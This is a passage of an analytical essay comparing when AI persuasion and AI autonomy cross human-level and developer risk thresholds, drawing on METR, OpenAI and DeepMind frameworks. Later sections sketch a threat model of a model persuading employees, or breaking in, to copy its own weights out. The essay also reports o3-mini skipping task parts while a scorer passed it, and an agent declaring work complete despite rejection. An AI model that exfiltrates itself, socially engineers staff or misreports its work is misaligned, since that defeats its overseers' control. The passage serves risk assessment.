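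Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully describe a model, and chose it mainly for simplicity. It predicts benchmark results fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 between predicted and actual scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham that found a second pattern in the scores, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which Burnham called "Claudiness". If a model can be strong at coding but weak at mathematics, its coding and persuasion abilities might also differ.

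None of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list tests persuasion. The closest is probably a test of creative story-writing. So the index's good fit isn't evidence that persuasion depends on the same ability as the tasks the benchmarks do test. It might, since knowledge and fluent writing help with persuasion as well as many other tasks. To find out, researchers would need to measure persuasion in many of the models that already have an index value and compare the results with what the index predicts.

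The prediction errors would be more useful than the combined index. If they looked random, one ability might be enough to explain the results. If newer models were consistently more persuasive than predicted, persuasion might be improving faster than the abilities in the index. But an S-curve of the wrong shape could produce the same pattern, so researchers would have to check whether the pattern remained when they fitted a different curve.

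### Scales of task demands

Measuring several abilities separately avoids assuming that one number is enough. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) wrote 18 sets of instructions that an AI model uses to rate what each task demands. Comparing these ratings with a system's successes and failures gives an estimate of its ability on each scale. Their test collection contains 16,108 rated questions from 20 benchmarks, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*.

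*Scales++* (2025), a paper about more efficient testing, lists 16 of these scales, each from 0 to 5, including logical reasoning, verbal expression and several kinds of knowledge. None is for persuasion, and the closest is "mind modelling and social cognition". Persuading a sceptic might rate highly on that scale and on verbal expression, and a long programming task on logical reasoning.

This approach preserves differences between abilities that a single index would average out. It can also predict success on an individual new task, not just an average score. In the 2025 preprint of *General Scales*, Zhou and co-authors describe the levels as not specific to any population, so a level, unlike a human percentile, shouldn't depend on who is in the comparison group.

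The profile can describe persuasion and autonomy, but it doesn't rank one above the other, because it doesn't show whether a level gained in social cognition equals a level gained in logical reasoning.

Persuasion also fits the rating method poorly because the difficulty of a task depends largely on the listener. Two tasks can both be worded "convince this person to support a higher minimum wage", even though one listener is undecided and the other has campaigned against it for years. A fuller description of the listener would help, but the ratings would still not account for a general rise in distrust of chatbots.

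The scales could eventually cover propensities, meaning what a system tends to do, as well as ability. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, written by a secondary author of the work, looks forward to this extension. It would be useful for persuasion, since a system that can manipulate people but never tries to is less dangerous than one that tries often.

### Elo ratings

Elo ratings don't require anyone to rate task difficulty. A contestant's lead in points determines its chance of winning:

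chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400)).

Persuasion and software skill could both be rated in Elo points. In a persuasion match, two persuaders would each talk with a randomly chosen person about the same policy, and the one who shifted attitudes further would win. In a software match, two systems would attempt the same task, and the one that wrote the better program would win.

However, a lead in Elo points depends on how long a match is, because luck matters more in shorter matches and shrinks the lead. In the earlier example, where attitude changes had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, AI beat elite debaters in about 58% of single conversations, a lead of about 55 Elo points. If the same AI and debaters instead had 25 conversations each per match, and the side with the higher average attitude change won, AI would win 84% of the time and lead by about 290 points. With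 100 conversations each, it would win 98% of the time and lead by about 640.

Software ratings likewise depend on how many tasks make up a match, and there is no rule for how many conversations should count as one program.

Ho and colleagues point out that chess puzzles, like players, can have Elo ratings. Software tasks and sceptical listeners could have them too, in a single pool with the models. A model would beat a task by completing it and beat a sceptic by convincing them. But each model would then have one rating for both activities, which again assumes that both reflect one ability. Separate pools avoid that assumption, but the points in one have no fixed relation to the points in the other.

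Elo ratings for persuasion also take a lot of human effort to produce. Ho and colleagues note that Elo leaderboards for AI generally rely on repeated votes by people, whereas their index reuses existing scores. A persuasion match would take even more effort than a vote, because it requires at least two conversations with people who haven't already discussed the issue.

Ratings preserve the order of contestants within each pool, as long as the contestants can be ranked by one ability. If professional persuaders competed with AI systems in one pool and professional programmers did so in the other, the ratings would show when the best AI system overtook the median professional in each, even if the amount of ability a point represented differed between the pools.

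## Which human yardsticks give both trends the same threshold?

Researchers measure persuasion in percentage points and autonomy in hours, but "as good as a trained expert" means something for both. A threshold that refers to human performance can therefore come from the same rule on each side. Five such rules cover most of what people mean by human level:

- Matching a typical performer. AI shifts attitudes as far as the median untrained adult does, or completes long tasks as often as that adult does.
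- Matching a trained expert. The comparison is with the average person who has years of training or practice, such as a champion debater or a professional programmer.
- Exceeding every human tested. AI does better than the best individual in the experiment, at changing minds or at completing the tasks.
- Matching experts under equal limits. People and AI get the same amount of time and may write the same amount, in a conversation or on a project.
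- Replacing a hired professional at lower cost. A buyer pays AI less for the same result, such as money raised for a charity or a working piece of software.

A common threshold needs to compare AI with the same kind of people in both persuasion and autonomy. The AI persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues tested beat randomly recruited laypeople by 8.2 percentage points, while METR compares AI with professionals who have about five years of experience. Comparing these results directly would make AI look stronger at persuasion simply because its human opponents there were weaker. Few laypeople could speed up a stock-trading program 30-fold in eight hours, so AI probably passed laypeople at long software tasks early on, but METR's data on professionals can't show when.

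### A time horizon is not parity with humans

METR bases the length of a task on how long it took the people who completed it, and ignores how many people failed. A time horizon is therefore less of a comparison with people than it appears to be from its unit, human time.

A parity test also requires the rate at which people succeed at the same tasks with the same budget. Suppose ten professionals attempt a task and three of them finish, each in about four hours. METR would record a four-hour task. An AI system that completes it in 40% of runs would fall below the 50% threshold, although it succeeds more often than the professionals did. If all ten had finished in four hours, METR would have recorded the same length, and an AI system with a 60% success rate would pass the threshold despite succeeding less often than the professionals.

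When Kwa and colleagues at METR calculated a 50% horizon for their own professionals, they got about 1.5 hours, even though they paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task. They consider this figure artificially low because their payment scheme gave people a reason to guess quickly, or to give up on a hard task and earn more on the next one.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, uses these data for a parity test. It compares METR's success curve for people with the curve for each AI system and finds the task length at which the two cross:

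log₂(t) = (α_AI − α_human) / (β_AI − β_human)

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks of that length. But it succeeded more often than METR's professionals on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, where both succeeded only a little over a third of the time.

The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.5 gives 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The number is so large because the curves for Claude and for people are nearly parallel, with slopes of 0.40 and 0.38. The post doesn't present it as a literal estimate. METR's curve for people implies that they complete 22% of 16-hour tasks. If the post instead assumes that better-motivated professionals would complete 50%, the crossing point for Opus 4.5 falls to 36 minutes.

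Both calculations use the same AI results. The human success rate, which METR did not set out to measure, determines whether Opus 4.5 had reached expert level at all practical task lengths or only on tasks of about half an hour.

METR later corrected part of the problem in its study of other kinds of work by lengthening a task's estimated time when it knew that people often failed the task. This makes the task lengths fairer, but a 50% horizon still compares AI's success rate with a fixed 50% instead of with people's success rate.

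### The same task on the same clock

A simpler test gives people and AI the same problem and the same number of hours. RE-Bench, an early example from 2024, has seven problems in machine-learning research, such as making a training script run faster or turning GPT-2 into a useful chatbot. Experts had eight hours to get the best score they could, and they could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores. Kwa and colleagues count an AI run as a success if it reaches the average score of experts who spent seven to nine hours, so success on RE-Bench means matching an expert, unlike on most of METR's tasks.

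RE-Bench also compared AI agents and experts at several time budgets. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents of that period did better than experts on AI research tasks when time was short and worse when it was long. This may be partly because people are slow to get started. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings of their professionals and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Human results on short budgets therefore reflect this start-up time as much as skill.

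AI has since passed people at longer budgets. Anthropic hires engineers with a test in which they make code run faster on a simulated chip, and Hume, in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, reports that more than 1,000 candidates have completed it. The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants* describes what happened as Claude improved:

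| Model | Result on the hiring test |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | More than half of candidates would have scored higher by handing Claude the whole task |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Beat nearly all human solutions within the four-hour limit |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Matched the best candidates within a new limit of two hours |

Claude went from matching the median candidate to matching the best in less than a year. But people with unlimited time could still beat Opus 4.5, sometimes by a wide margin, so only the time people needed to catch up had changed.

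Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives another comparison. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Claude's speedup therefore passed what a skilled person can achieve in a working day between those two dates.

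The result doesn't show how Claude compares with someone who has a month. The first few doublings of speed may also be much easier or much harder than later ones, so 52 against 4 doesn't mean Claude is 13 times as good. Anthropic had also chosen the goal and how to measure it in advance, so Claude never had to decide what was worth doing.

AI has done much worse at open-ended work. In a six-day study from July 2026, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 started from the same point as two human teams preparing conference papers. It did a lot of engineering, but experts rejected both of its papers, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

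More time would probably not have saved these papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that both runs spent less than half of their AI usage budget. In one, the agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and then never changed its approach again, though it had 110 hours left. One agent declared its project complete seven hours early, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. An equal budget is still fair, but these runs show that AI may not use all of it. Testers can remind an agent to continue, as another benchmark's team did with GPT-5.5, but an agent that needs reminding is less autonomous.

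### Beating every person tested

Persuasion meets this rule, since no human in the first two experiments did better than the AI average of 13.9 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates for 275 people, because 43 debaters took part both before and after coaching. The highest estimate was 9.9 pp, for a coached debater.

The statistical model behind these estimates pulls each person's result towards the average for their group, because someone who had only about 18 conversations might have done well by luck. Without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 results were significantly above AI at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 16 if everyone were exactly as good as AI, so these three are weak evidence that anyone was better.

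This rule becomes stricter as researchers test more people, because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional. So beating all 275 persuaders is not equivalent to beating all of Anthropic's 1,000 candidates. Neither group includes everyone who might be best. The persuasion experiments, for example, had no famous politicians or top salespeople.

METR's tasks can't test the rule because METR checked that at least one person had completed each task. Even a perfect AI system could only equal the best human result on each one. The hiring test is more suitable because scores can keep rising, but Opus 4.5 only matched the best candidates on the two-hour version.

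### Whether to slow AI down in both tests

The slowed AI tied with coached debaters, with a gap of 0.0 percentage points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). This result meets a threshold of matching experts if a difference of up to 1.7 points is small enough to ignore.

However, the limits applied to each message, and the slowed AI's conversations were longer, averaging 6.4 turns against 4.7 for coached debaters. The AI averaged 55 words per message and the debaters 59, so the AI wrote roughly 350 words per conversation and the debaters roughly 280. If the researchers had limited the whole conversation instead, the AI might have done slightly worse than the debaters.

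Autonomy tests cap each run but otherwise don't count how long AI takes. METR limits time and tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes), then checks that the model had enough tokens. Leaderboards rank systems by how much they complete. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of 122 professional workflows, Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 both passed 43.4%, but Kimi's listed runtime was 61 hours and Claude's was 177.

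Limiting AI to the time people take would hardly change METR's results, since AI is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. But the results could change a great deal if AI had to produce its output at a human pace. If the totals on the Snorkel AI leaderboard cover all 122 workflows, Opus 5.5 wrote about 176,000 tokens for each one, in about 87 minutes. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 132,000 words, which would take about 61 hours at the slowed persuader's pace of 36 words a minute.

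But that limit would be much stricter than the one in the persuasion experiment. An agent's tokens include its reasoning and the commands it tries, while a programmer thinks without typing. That experiment restricted what the AI sent, so the closest equivalent for software would restrict the length of the finished program. Since a program has to be about as long as the job requires, such a limit would probably make little difference.

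The argument for slowing AI down in both tests is that it separates skill from volume. In software, an agent that can try thousands of versions of a program against an automatic timer may find a fast one without understanding much. Results from slowed-down AI may also better predict performance in settings where speed can't help. In a phone call, for example, an AI can't deliver 294 words in under a second, because the listener has to hear them.

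The argument against discounting speed is that it is part of what AI can do, just as people value a calculator partly because it is faster than a clerk. Speed can also add to the danger, because people have less time to notice what an agent is doing if it does a week's work in an afternoon.

Anthropic's work on supervising AI shows how much the choice of time limit can matter. Two human researchers spent about a week trying to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Claude agents closed 97% but worked a combined 800 hours, ten times the researchers' total if each researcher worked 40 hours. Because the agents ran in parallel, the comparison would count as fair under a limit on days but not under a limit on total hours.

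The AI should be tested with limits when the comparison is about skill and without them when it is about danger. Either choice is defensible if it applies to both persuasion and autonomy. It would be misleading to cite a limited AI's tie with coached debaters as evidence that AI persuasion is only at human level, and then compare that result with an autonomous agent that had no such limits.

### What the same result costs

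The donation experiment allows a cost comparison for persuasion. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, and conversations lasted a median of ten minutes. If a charity paid only for the minutes spent talking, a ten-minute conversation would cost £23.33.

Current prices for AI software work give a cautious estimate of what a persuasive AI chat costs. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tests models on 21 small programming tasks, such as fixing a reported bug, with three runs of each. In September 2026, all 63 runs cost $75 with Claude Fable 5.1, or $1.19 each. If a persuasive chat costs as much as one of these runs, and a pound is worth $1.30, the chat costs £0.92. This is probably too high, because a coding agent has to read files and try out its changes. The donation experiment used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, so the calculation also assumes that Claude Fable 5.1 would raise as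 much.

| | Canvasser | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a conversation | £23.33 | £0.92 |
| Increase in the average donation | 6.6 pence | 21.3 pence |
| Cost per extra £1 donated | about £350 | about £4.30 |

AI is about 80 times cheaper for the same result. Canvassers would have to work for £1.70 an hour to match AI's price, so it hardly matters that the £140 rate may be far above what they normally earn. Neither price includes the cost of finding someone willing to chat, but if that added £2 per person, AI would still be almost 30 times cheaper.

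Both persuaders cost more than they raised, though, so neither would have been worth hiring. Participants could give at most £1, so this is weak evidence about real fundraising. With the same donations, AI would pay for itself only if each conversation cost less than 21 pence.

In software, somebody also has to check the work. Kwa and colleagues say that AI is competitive when its total cost is lower than that of having the people who maintain the software do the job. In their trial, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to assess each AI attempt. Assume that a maintainer costs $100 an hour, that this checking time also applies to the Rails tasks, and that the maintainer spots every failure. Fable 5.1 solved 58 of 63 runs, so a successful repair costs

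($1.19 + $5.83) / 0.92 = $7.63.

AI is then cheaper for any repair that would take the maintainer more than about 4.6 minutes. Most of the cost comes from checking the repairs. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model, completed all 63 runs for 91 cents and solved 73% of them. But a successful repair with it costs $8.01, more than with Fable 5.1, because the maintainer has to check more failures.

The rule is much harder to meet outside software. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture and video animation. Professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on the projects, which were worth over $140,000 in total, or about 25 hours and $580 each. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 produced acceptable work on 15.8% of the projects. The best system managed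 2.5% when the benchmark came out.

At a 15.8% success rate, a client who tried AI first would usually still have to hire the professional. If successes are equally likely on cheap and expensive projects, each attempt saves an average of 15.8% of $580, or about $92, so trying AI first is worthwhile when running it and checking the result cost less than that.

### Which ability meets each rule first

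The table applies the rules to text persuasion measured right after a chat, and to autonomy wherever someone has compared AI with people.

| Rule | Persuasion | Autonomy | Resulting order | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a typical performer | Met | No adequate data on laypeople | Unknown | None |
| Matching a trained expert | Met | Met on some software tasks of a few hours, not met in open-ended research | Unclear for software, persuasion first for research | Low for software, moderate for research |
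| Exceeding every human tested | Met | Matched but not exceeded on a two-hour test, not met without a time limit | Persuasion first | Low |
| Matching experts under equal limits | Met, as a tie | Met on some tests with equal time, no adequate data with equal output | Unknown | None |
| Replacing a professional at lower cost | Met for small donations | Met for small software repairs, not met for most freelance projects | Unclear for software, persuasion first for freelance work | Low for software, moderate for freelance work |

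Autonomy doesn't come first in any row, but that supports "persuasion arrives first" less than it seems to. A chat of ten or fourteen minutes is a small part of a persuader's job, much as a bug fix is a small part of a programmer's. Persuasion leads most clearly in the rows that compare these chats with a whole research project or freelance commission. When both tasks are short and well defined, AI meets most of the rules for both abilities, and the available tests can't show for which ability it met them first.

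Data on the cost of long conversations, for example, are missing. A canvasser might spend months winning over a major donor, and no experiment has tested whether AI could do that at any price.

### Lasting persuasion and work beyond software

Depending on which of two changes are made to the cost rule, the two trends can reach the threshold in any order. The first change requires that people still give more several months later, which neither AI nor the canvassers achieved in the donation experiment. The second requires AI to replace professionals across freelance work, not only in small software repairs.

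| | Persuasion counts right after the chat | Persuasion must last for months |
|---|---|---|
| Small software repairs | Both have arrived, order unknown | Autonomy first |
| Most kinds of freelance work | Persuasion first | Neither has arrived |

The appropriate column depends on whether the buyer needs the effect to last. A charity that asks for a single gift keeps the money even if the donor loses interest the next day. A charity that needs monthly donors depends on a lasting effect, as does a party campaigning months before an election.

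Requiring persuasion to last affects the rule about trained experts differently. AI kept a small average lead over human persuaders on policy attitudes, but the human effect had faded so much that it was easy to beat. The combined figure also doesn't show whether AI kept its lead over the elite debaters in particular.

Human performance is a less useful yardstick when humans also fail at the task. If hardly anyone can change a stranger's mind for a year with one conversation, an AI can be the best persuader in the experiment and still fail to change minds for that long.

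## Do developers' risk thresholds give a common scale?

Even when humans also fail at a task, a threshold can be based on the harm that success would cause. AI developers use such thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. For 16 months, OpenAI graded persuasion and autonomy on the same four levels, which seems to provide the common scale that a comparison needs.

### OpenAI's four levels

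*Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) sets OpenAI's rules for catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or severely harm many people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracked four sources of these risks: cyberattacks, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, persuasion, and model autonomy. It rated each as low, medium, high or critical. The table paraphrases the levels for persuasion and autonomy.

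| Level | Persuasion | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article | Takes single actions when explicitly told to |
| Medium | As persuasive as typical human content, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a random person | Reliably chains varied actions and acquires resources, for example by renting a server, or completes well-specified coding tasks in a small, self-contained project |
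| High | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Completes new, open-ended machine-learning tasks in a company's working code that bring AI significantly closer to improving itself |
| Critical | Convinces almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Survives and copies itself profitably with minimal instructions, or gets past current security to copy itself out, or does AI research with no human help |

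OpenAI didn't define a country-wide change agent, but presumably meant someone like a popular national politician.

The persuasion levels describe the quality of an article or conversation, but much of the danger comes from how cheaply a model can produce one. A single op-ed does little harm. OpenAI compares a model that can write any number of them for almost nothing to a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce, which both scammers and political campaigns could use.

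The levels had the same consequences for both abilities. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or below in every category after safety measures, and would not develop a model further if it still rated critical in any. A model's overall level was its highest level in any category, so medium persuasion and medium autonomy counted equally.

### Persuasion reached medium first

OpenAI published its ratings in system cards. The table starts with the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) and ends with the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers a tool that searches the web and writes long reports.

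| Date of the card | Model | Persuasion | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 August 2024 | GPT-4o | Medium | Low |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview and o1-mini | Medium | Low |
| 5 December 2024 | o1 | Medium | Low |
| 31 January 2025 | o3-mini | Medium | Medium |
| 25 February 2025 | Deep research | Medium | Medium |

Persuasion reached the medium risk threshold 176 days, or almost six months, before autonomy did. Measured by model release dates, the lead is closer to nine months, because GPT-4o had been in public use since May 2024.

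GPT-4o only just reached OpenAI's medium risk level for persuasion. OpenAI measured how far the model's articles and chatbots changed people's opinions on political topics, and compared them with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive overall, but it did better in 3 of 12 comparisons, which was enough for a medium rating under thresholds OpenAI had registered in advance.

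OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice as low risk for persuasion. In a study of more than 3,800 people, the model's spoken conversations shifted opinions 65% as far as conversations with humans did, and its audio clips shifted them 78% as far as human recordings. Persuasion's six-month lead over autonomy therefore depends on the rating for text. If OpenAI had rated models by voice alone, persuasion would have reached medium later, but these system cards don't show when.

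OpenAI's o3-mini reached medium autonomy because of one test, SWE-bench Verified, in which models try to fix real problems reported in public software projects. According to its system card, o3-mini solved 61% of the problems with tools OpenAI had built for internal use, but only 39% with the simpler scaffold OpenAI used for its other models. o1 solved 48% with that scaffold and remained at low autonomy.

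o3-mini did worse than o1 when both used the same scaffold. The card gives no result for o1 with the internal tools. If o1 would have reached medium with them, autonomy had crossed the threshold by 5 December, and persuasion's lead was 119 days rather than 176.

The word "or" in the definition of medium autonomy had the opposite effect, because models could qualify by either acquiring resources or completing well-specified coding tasks. OpenAI's o3-mini qualified only through coding. OpenAI also tested steps a model would need to take to acquire resources and spread, such as setting up a server that runs another AI model. The automatic scorer sometimes passed o3-mini, but people who checked the runs found it had skipped major parts of the tasks, for example by using an easier model than the one requested. If OpenAI had required both abilities, autonomy would still have been low in January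 2025 and persuasion's lead would have been longer.

### The same label for different dangers

Nothing in OpenAI's framework ensures that medium persuasion is as dangerous as medium autonomy. OpenAI called its levels speculative and explained each one separately instead of deriving them all from a common measure such as expected harm.

OpenAI explained its medium level for persuasion by listing harms, including scams, biased journalism and effects on politics. For autonomy, it wrote that a model at this level understands programming well and copes moderately well with real-world errors, which describes a skill but not who would be harmed.

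OpenAI also seems to have required more skill for a medium rating in autonomy than in persuasion. To reach medium persuasion, a model only had to be as persuasive as typical human-written content. But OpenAI's o1 system card reports that METR tested an early version of o1 on long computer tasks and found that it did about as well as people who had two hours per task, and OpenAI still rated o1's autonomy as low. The comparison is rough because METR had to adapt the scaffold to get this result and its tasks differ from OpenAI's. Even so, roughly human performance earned a medium rating in persuasion and a low one in autonomy, which alone could explain why persuasion reached medium first.

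Two models at the same level could also pose quite different dangers. OpenAI rated both deep research and o3-mini as medium for persuasion, but in a game where a model has to trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word, deep research won 24% of the time and o3-mini 62%. OpenAI also described deep research as ill-suited to mass persuasion because it was slow, expensive to run and limited in how often people could use it.

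OpenAI had little reason to make the two medium levels match, because reaching medium didn't prevent a release. A forum commentary on the GPT-4o card, also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, argues that the medium thresholds "don't matter at all" and that the high ones are alarmingly high. The first claim is slightly exaggerated, because when persuasion reached medium, OpenAI trained its models to refuse some political persuasion tasks and increased its monitoring. But OpenAI later removed the low and medium levels from the framework, explaining that they had played no operational role.

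Thresholds at the higher levels would have mattered more, and the order could easily have been different there. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (December 2023), Zvi thought the threshold for a "high" autonomy rating was set too high, as were all the thresholds for "critical" ratings. If he was right, a model could have become dangerously autonomous while still rated "medium".

The critical level for persuasion is especially demanding because it requires an AI to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, which no human can do. An AI could cause a catastrophe by convincing only a few people with access to a weapon or a power grid. Critical autonomy has several alternative definitions, and a model could meet it by, for example, finding without human help a way to train AI with half the computing power. Autonomy might therefore have reached critical first even though persuasion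 reached medium first.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a revision from 15 April 2025, no longer includes persuasion. OpenAI now tracks an ability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for the ability to cause severe harm.
- Tests can measure the ability, and their results closely follow the potential for that harm.
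- The harm is severe, meaning that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.
- The harm is new, in that nobody could cause it on that scale or at that cost with the tools of, for example, 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI says that persuasion risks do not fit these criteria but does not specify which ones they fail. It also argues that many of these risks need society-wide solutions. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

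Measurement was probably a large part of the problem. Two months earlier, OpenAI wrote in the deep research card that real-world harm also depends on how people personalise content, how widely they distribute it and how often others see it. The influence campaigns it had detected often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence, which a grade for one written argument doesn't measure.

The last criterion is a weaker reason to exclude persuasion. Changes of opinion tend to fade, as they did in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, but their consequences can remain. An election result stands even if voters later change their minds, and an employee who reveals a password can't take it back.

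Outside observers disagreed about how much the change mattered. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or cover it in its existing guidelines. The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that OpenAI left persuasion out of its new "research categories", which cover abilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. The objection is fair because OpenAI created those categories partly for risks that it couldn't yet measure well. In 2023 it had used a model with high persuasion as an example of how the framework would work, and planned to protect such a model from theft by foreign disinformation groups.

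OpenAI also divided autonomy into three parts. It tracks AI self-improvement, while long-range autonomy and the ability to replicate and adapt are research categories. Self-improvement reaches "high" when a model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "critical" when AI research is fully automated. Signs of this would be a superhuman research agent, or several months in which each new generation of models took a fifth as long as in 2024.

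The revised levels are closer to a common rule. OpenAI defines high as a significant increase in existing risks of severe harm, and critical as an unprecedented way of causing such harm. But the danger at the high level still differs by category. For biological weapons, high means that terrorist attacks become significantly more likely, and OpenAI requires security against theft and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. For self-improvement, high is an early sign that progress may be speeding up, and OpenAI requires only security against theft.

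Persuasion is still part of one definition, that of long-range autonomy. This means carrying out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". Social engineering means tricking people into giving access or information. If an attack requires it, then by definition a model can't reach the autonomy threshold for that attack before it is persuasive enough.

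OpenAI stopped publishing paired ratings for persuasion and autonomy when it revised its rules. Its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under the new rules, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement, and neither model reached high in any of these areas. OpenAI's ratings therefore show which of the two abilities reached medium first, but not which would reach high first.

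### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework has a similar purpose to OpenAI's. A model reaches the harmful manipulation threshold if people could use it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale.

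This definition suits a comparison by danger better than OpenAI's old levels do, because it requires a change in behaviour and refers directly to expected harm. It also covers whole series of interactions with a model. But it gives no number for how large the change or harm must be, so two evaluators could look at the same experiment and disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

DeepMind uses a different rule to set its thresholds for AI research. A model reaches one when it has made AI progress substantially faster than before, and another when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. These thresholds are based on speed and cost, so someone would still have to estimate how much harm would follow. If a model crossed the manipulation threshold a year before it could replace a research team, we would know which threshold it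 reached first, but not whether the two thresholds represent equal danger.

### What equal expected harm would require

A common threshold based on danger needs three things for each ability: a specific way in which it leads to harm, the least ability that is enough to cause that harm, and a test for that ability. The expected harm per year is then

number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

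If other people already cause the same harm without AI, only the increase counts.

The harm per success is often the hardest part to agree on. Comparing a manipulated election with a cyberattack on hospitals requires deciding how bad each one is. Researchers can avoid this judgment by choosing a single harm that both persuasion and autonomy could cause.

OpenAI's 2023 framework has the beginnings of such a pair among its examples of possible tests. One persuasion test is whether a model can convince employees to copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to a new location. One autonomy test is whether a model can break through the defences around its own weights. Either way, the weights end up outside the company's control, so the harm is about the same.

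Suppose we set both thresholds at an average of one successful theft every ten years, and a model could approach 200 employees or attempt 10 break-ins a year. These numbers are invented.

| | Persuading an employee | Breaking in |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | 10 |
| Success rate at the threshold | 0.05% | 1% |
| Trials without a success needed to rule out that rate | 6,000 | 300 |

The success rate needed to reach a given level of risk depends on the number of attempts. An expected 0.1 successes a year could come from 200 persuasion attempts with a 0.05% success rate or 10 break-in attempts with a 1% success rate. Because the model gets more chances to persuade employees, it can be much worse at persuasion than at breaking in and still be equally dangerous. OpenAI's critical level for persuasion requires the ability to convince almost anyone, which is far more than this harm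 requires.

The last row uses a rule of thumb from statistics. If none of n independent trials succeeds, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3/n. Testing the break-in threshold takes 300 automated runs, which is feasible. Testing the persuasion threshold takes 6,000 conversations with employees who don't know that they are in an experiment, and few companies have that many employees. Researchers would probably have to test an easier request on more people and estimate from those results, which makes the persuasion date less certain.

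None of the persuasion tests in the o3-mini and deep research cards measures whether an employee would break a security rule.

The critique of the 2025 framework also rejects defending only against dangers that someone can describe in detail, especially for autonomous replication. This is a good argument about safeguards, because a capable system might cause harm in a way that nobody had listed. But estimating a crossing date still requires a specific threshold, and therefore specific pathways to harm. The estimate is best read as the latest date on which the ability becomes dangerous, since a pathway that nobody has thought of might require less ability.

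### When defences change the order

The strongest objection to thresholds of equal expected harm is that harm depends on deployment and defences as well as on a model's ability. In the example, the number of attempts depends on how many employees the model can contact, and a company can quickly change that limit.

Defences can change the threshold even more. Suppose the company introduces a rule that two employees must approve any copying of the weights. The model now has to convince both. If it can still approach 200 pairs a year, and the two employees decide independently, the success rate per employee has to be

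√0.0005 = 2.2%

instead of 0.05%, about 45 times as high. The rule does nothing to stop a break-in that bypasses the approval system, so the threshold for autonomy stays at 1%. Persuasion might have crossed its old threshold years before autonomy and might cross the new one years after it, although no model has changed.

Researchers can deal with this by holding deployment and defences fixed. They would describe the defences in place on a stated date, assume the same ones for both abilities, and ask when AI could cause the chosen amount of harm despite them. OpenAI already does something similar when it compares AI's biological assistance with the tools available in 2021, or its researchers' work with their work in 2024.

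Assuming that defences stay fixed makes the forecast of actual harm less realistic, since companies will respond as AI improves. But the crossing date is still useful because it shows when existing defences stop being enough. For example, if a company learned that models could soon convince one employee in 2,000 to copy the weights, it would know when it needed the two-person rule.

Researchers could also repeat the comparison with several plausible sets of defences. If persuasion crosses its threshold first under every set, the order doesn't depend on which set is realistic. If adding the two-person rule reverses the order, dangerous persuasion arrives first only at companies without that rule.

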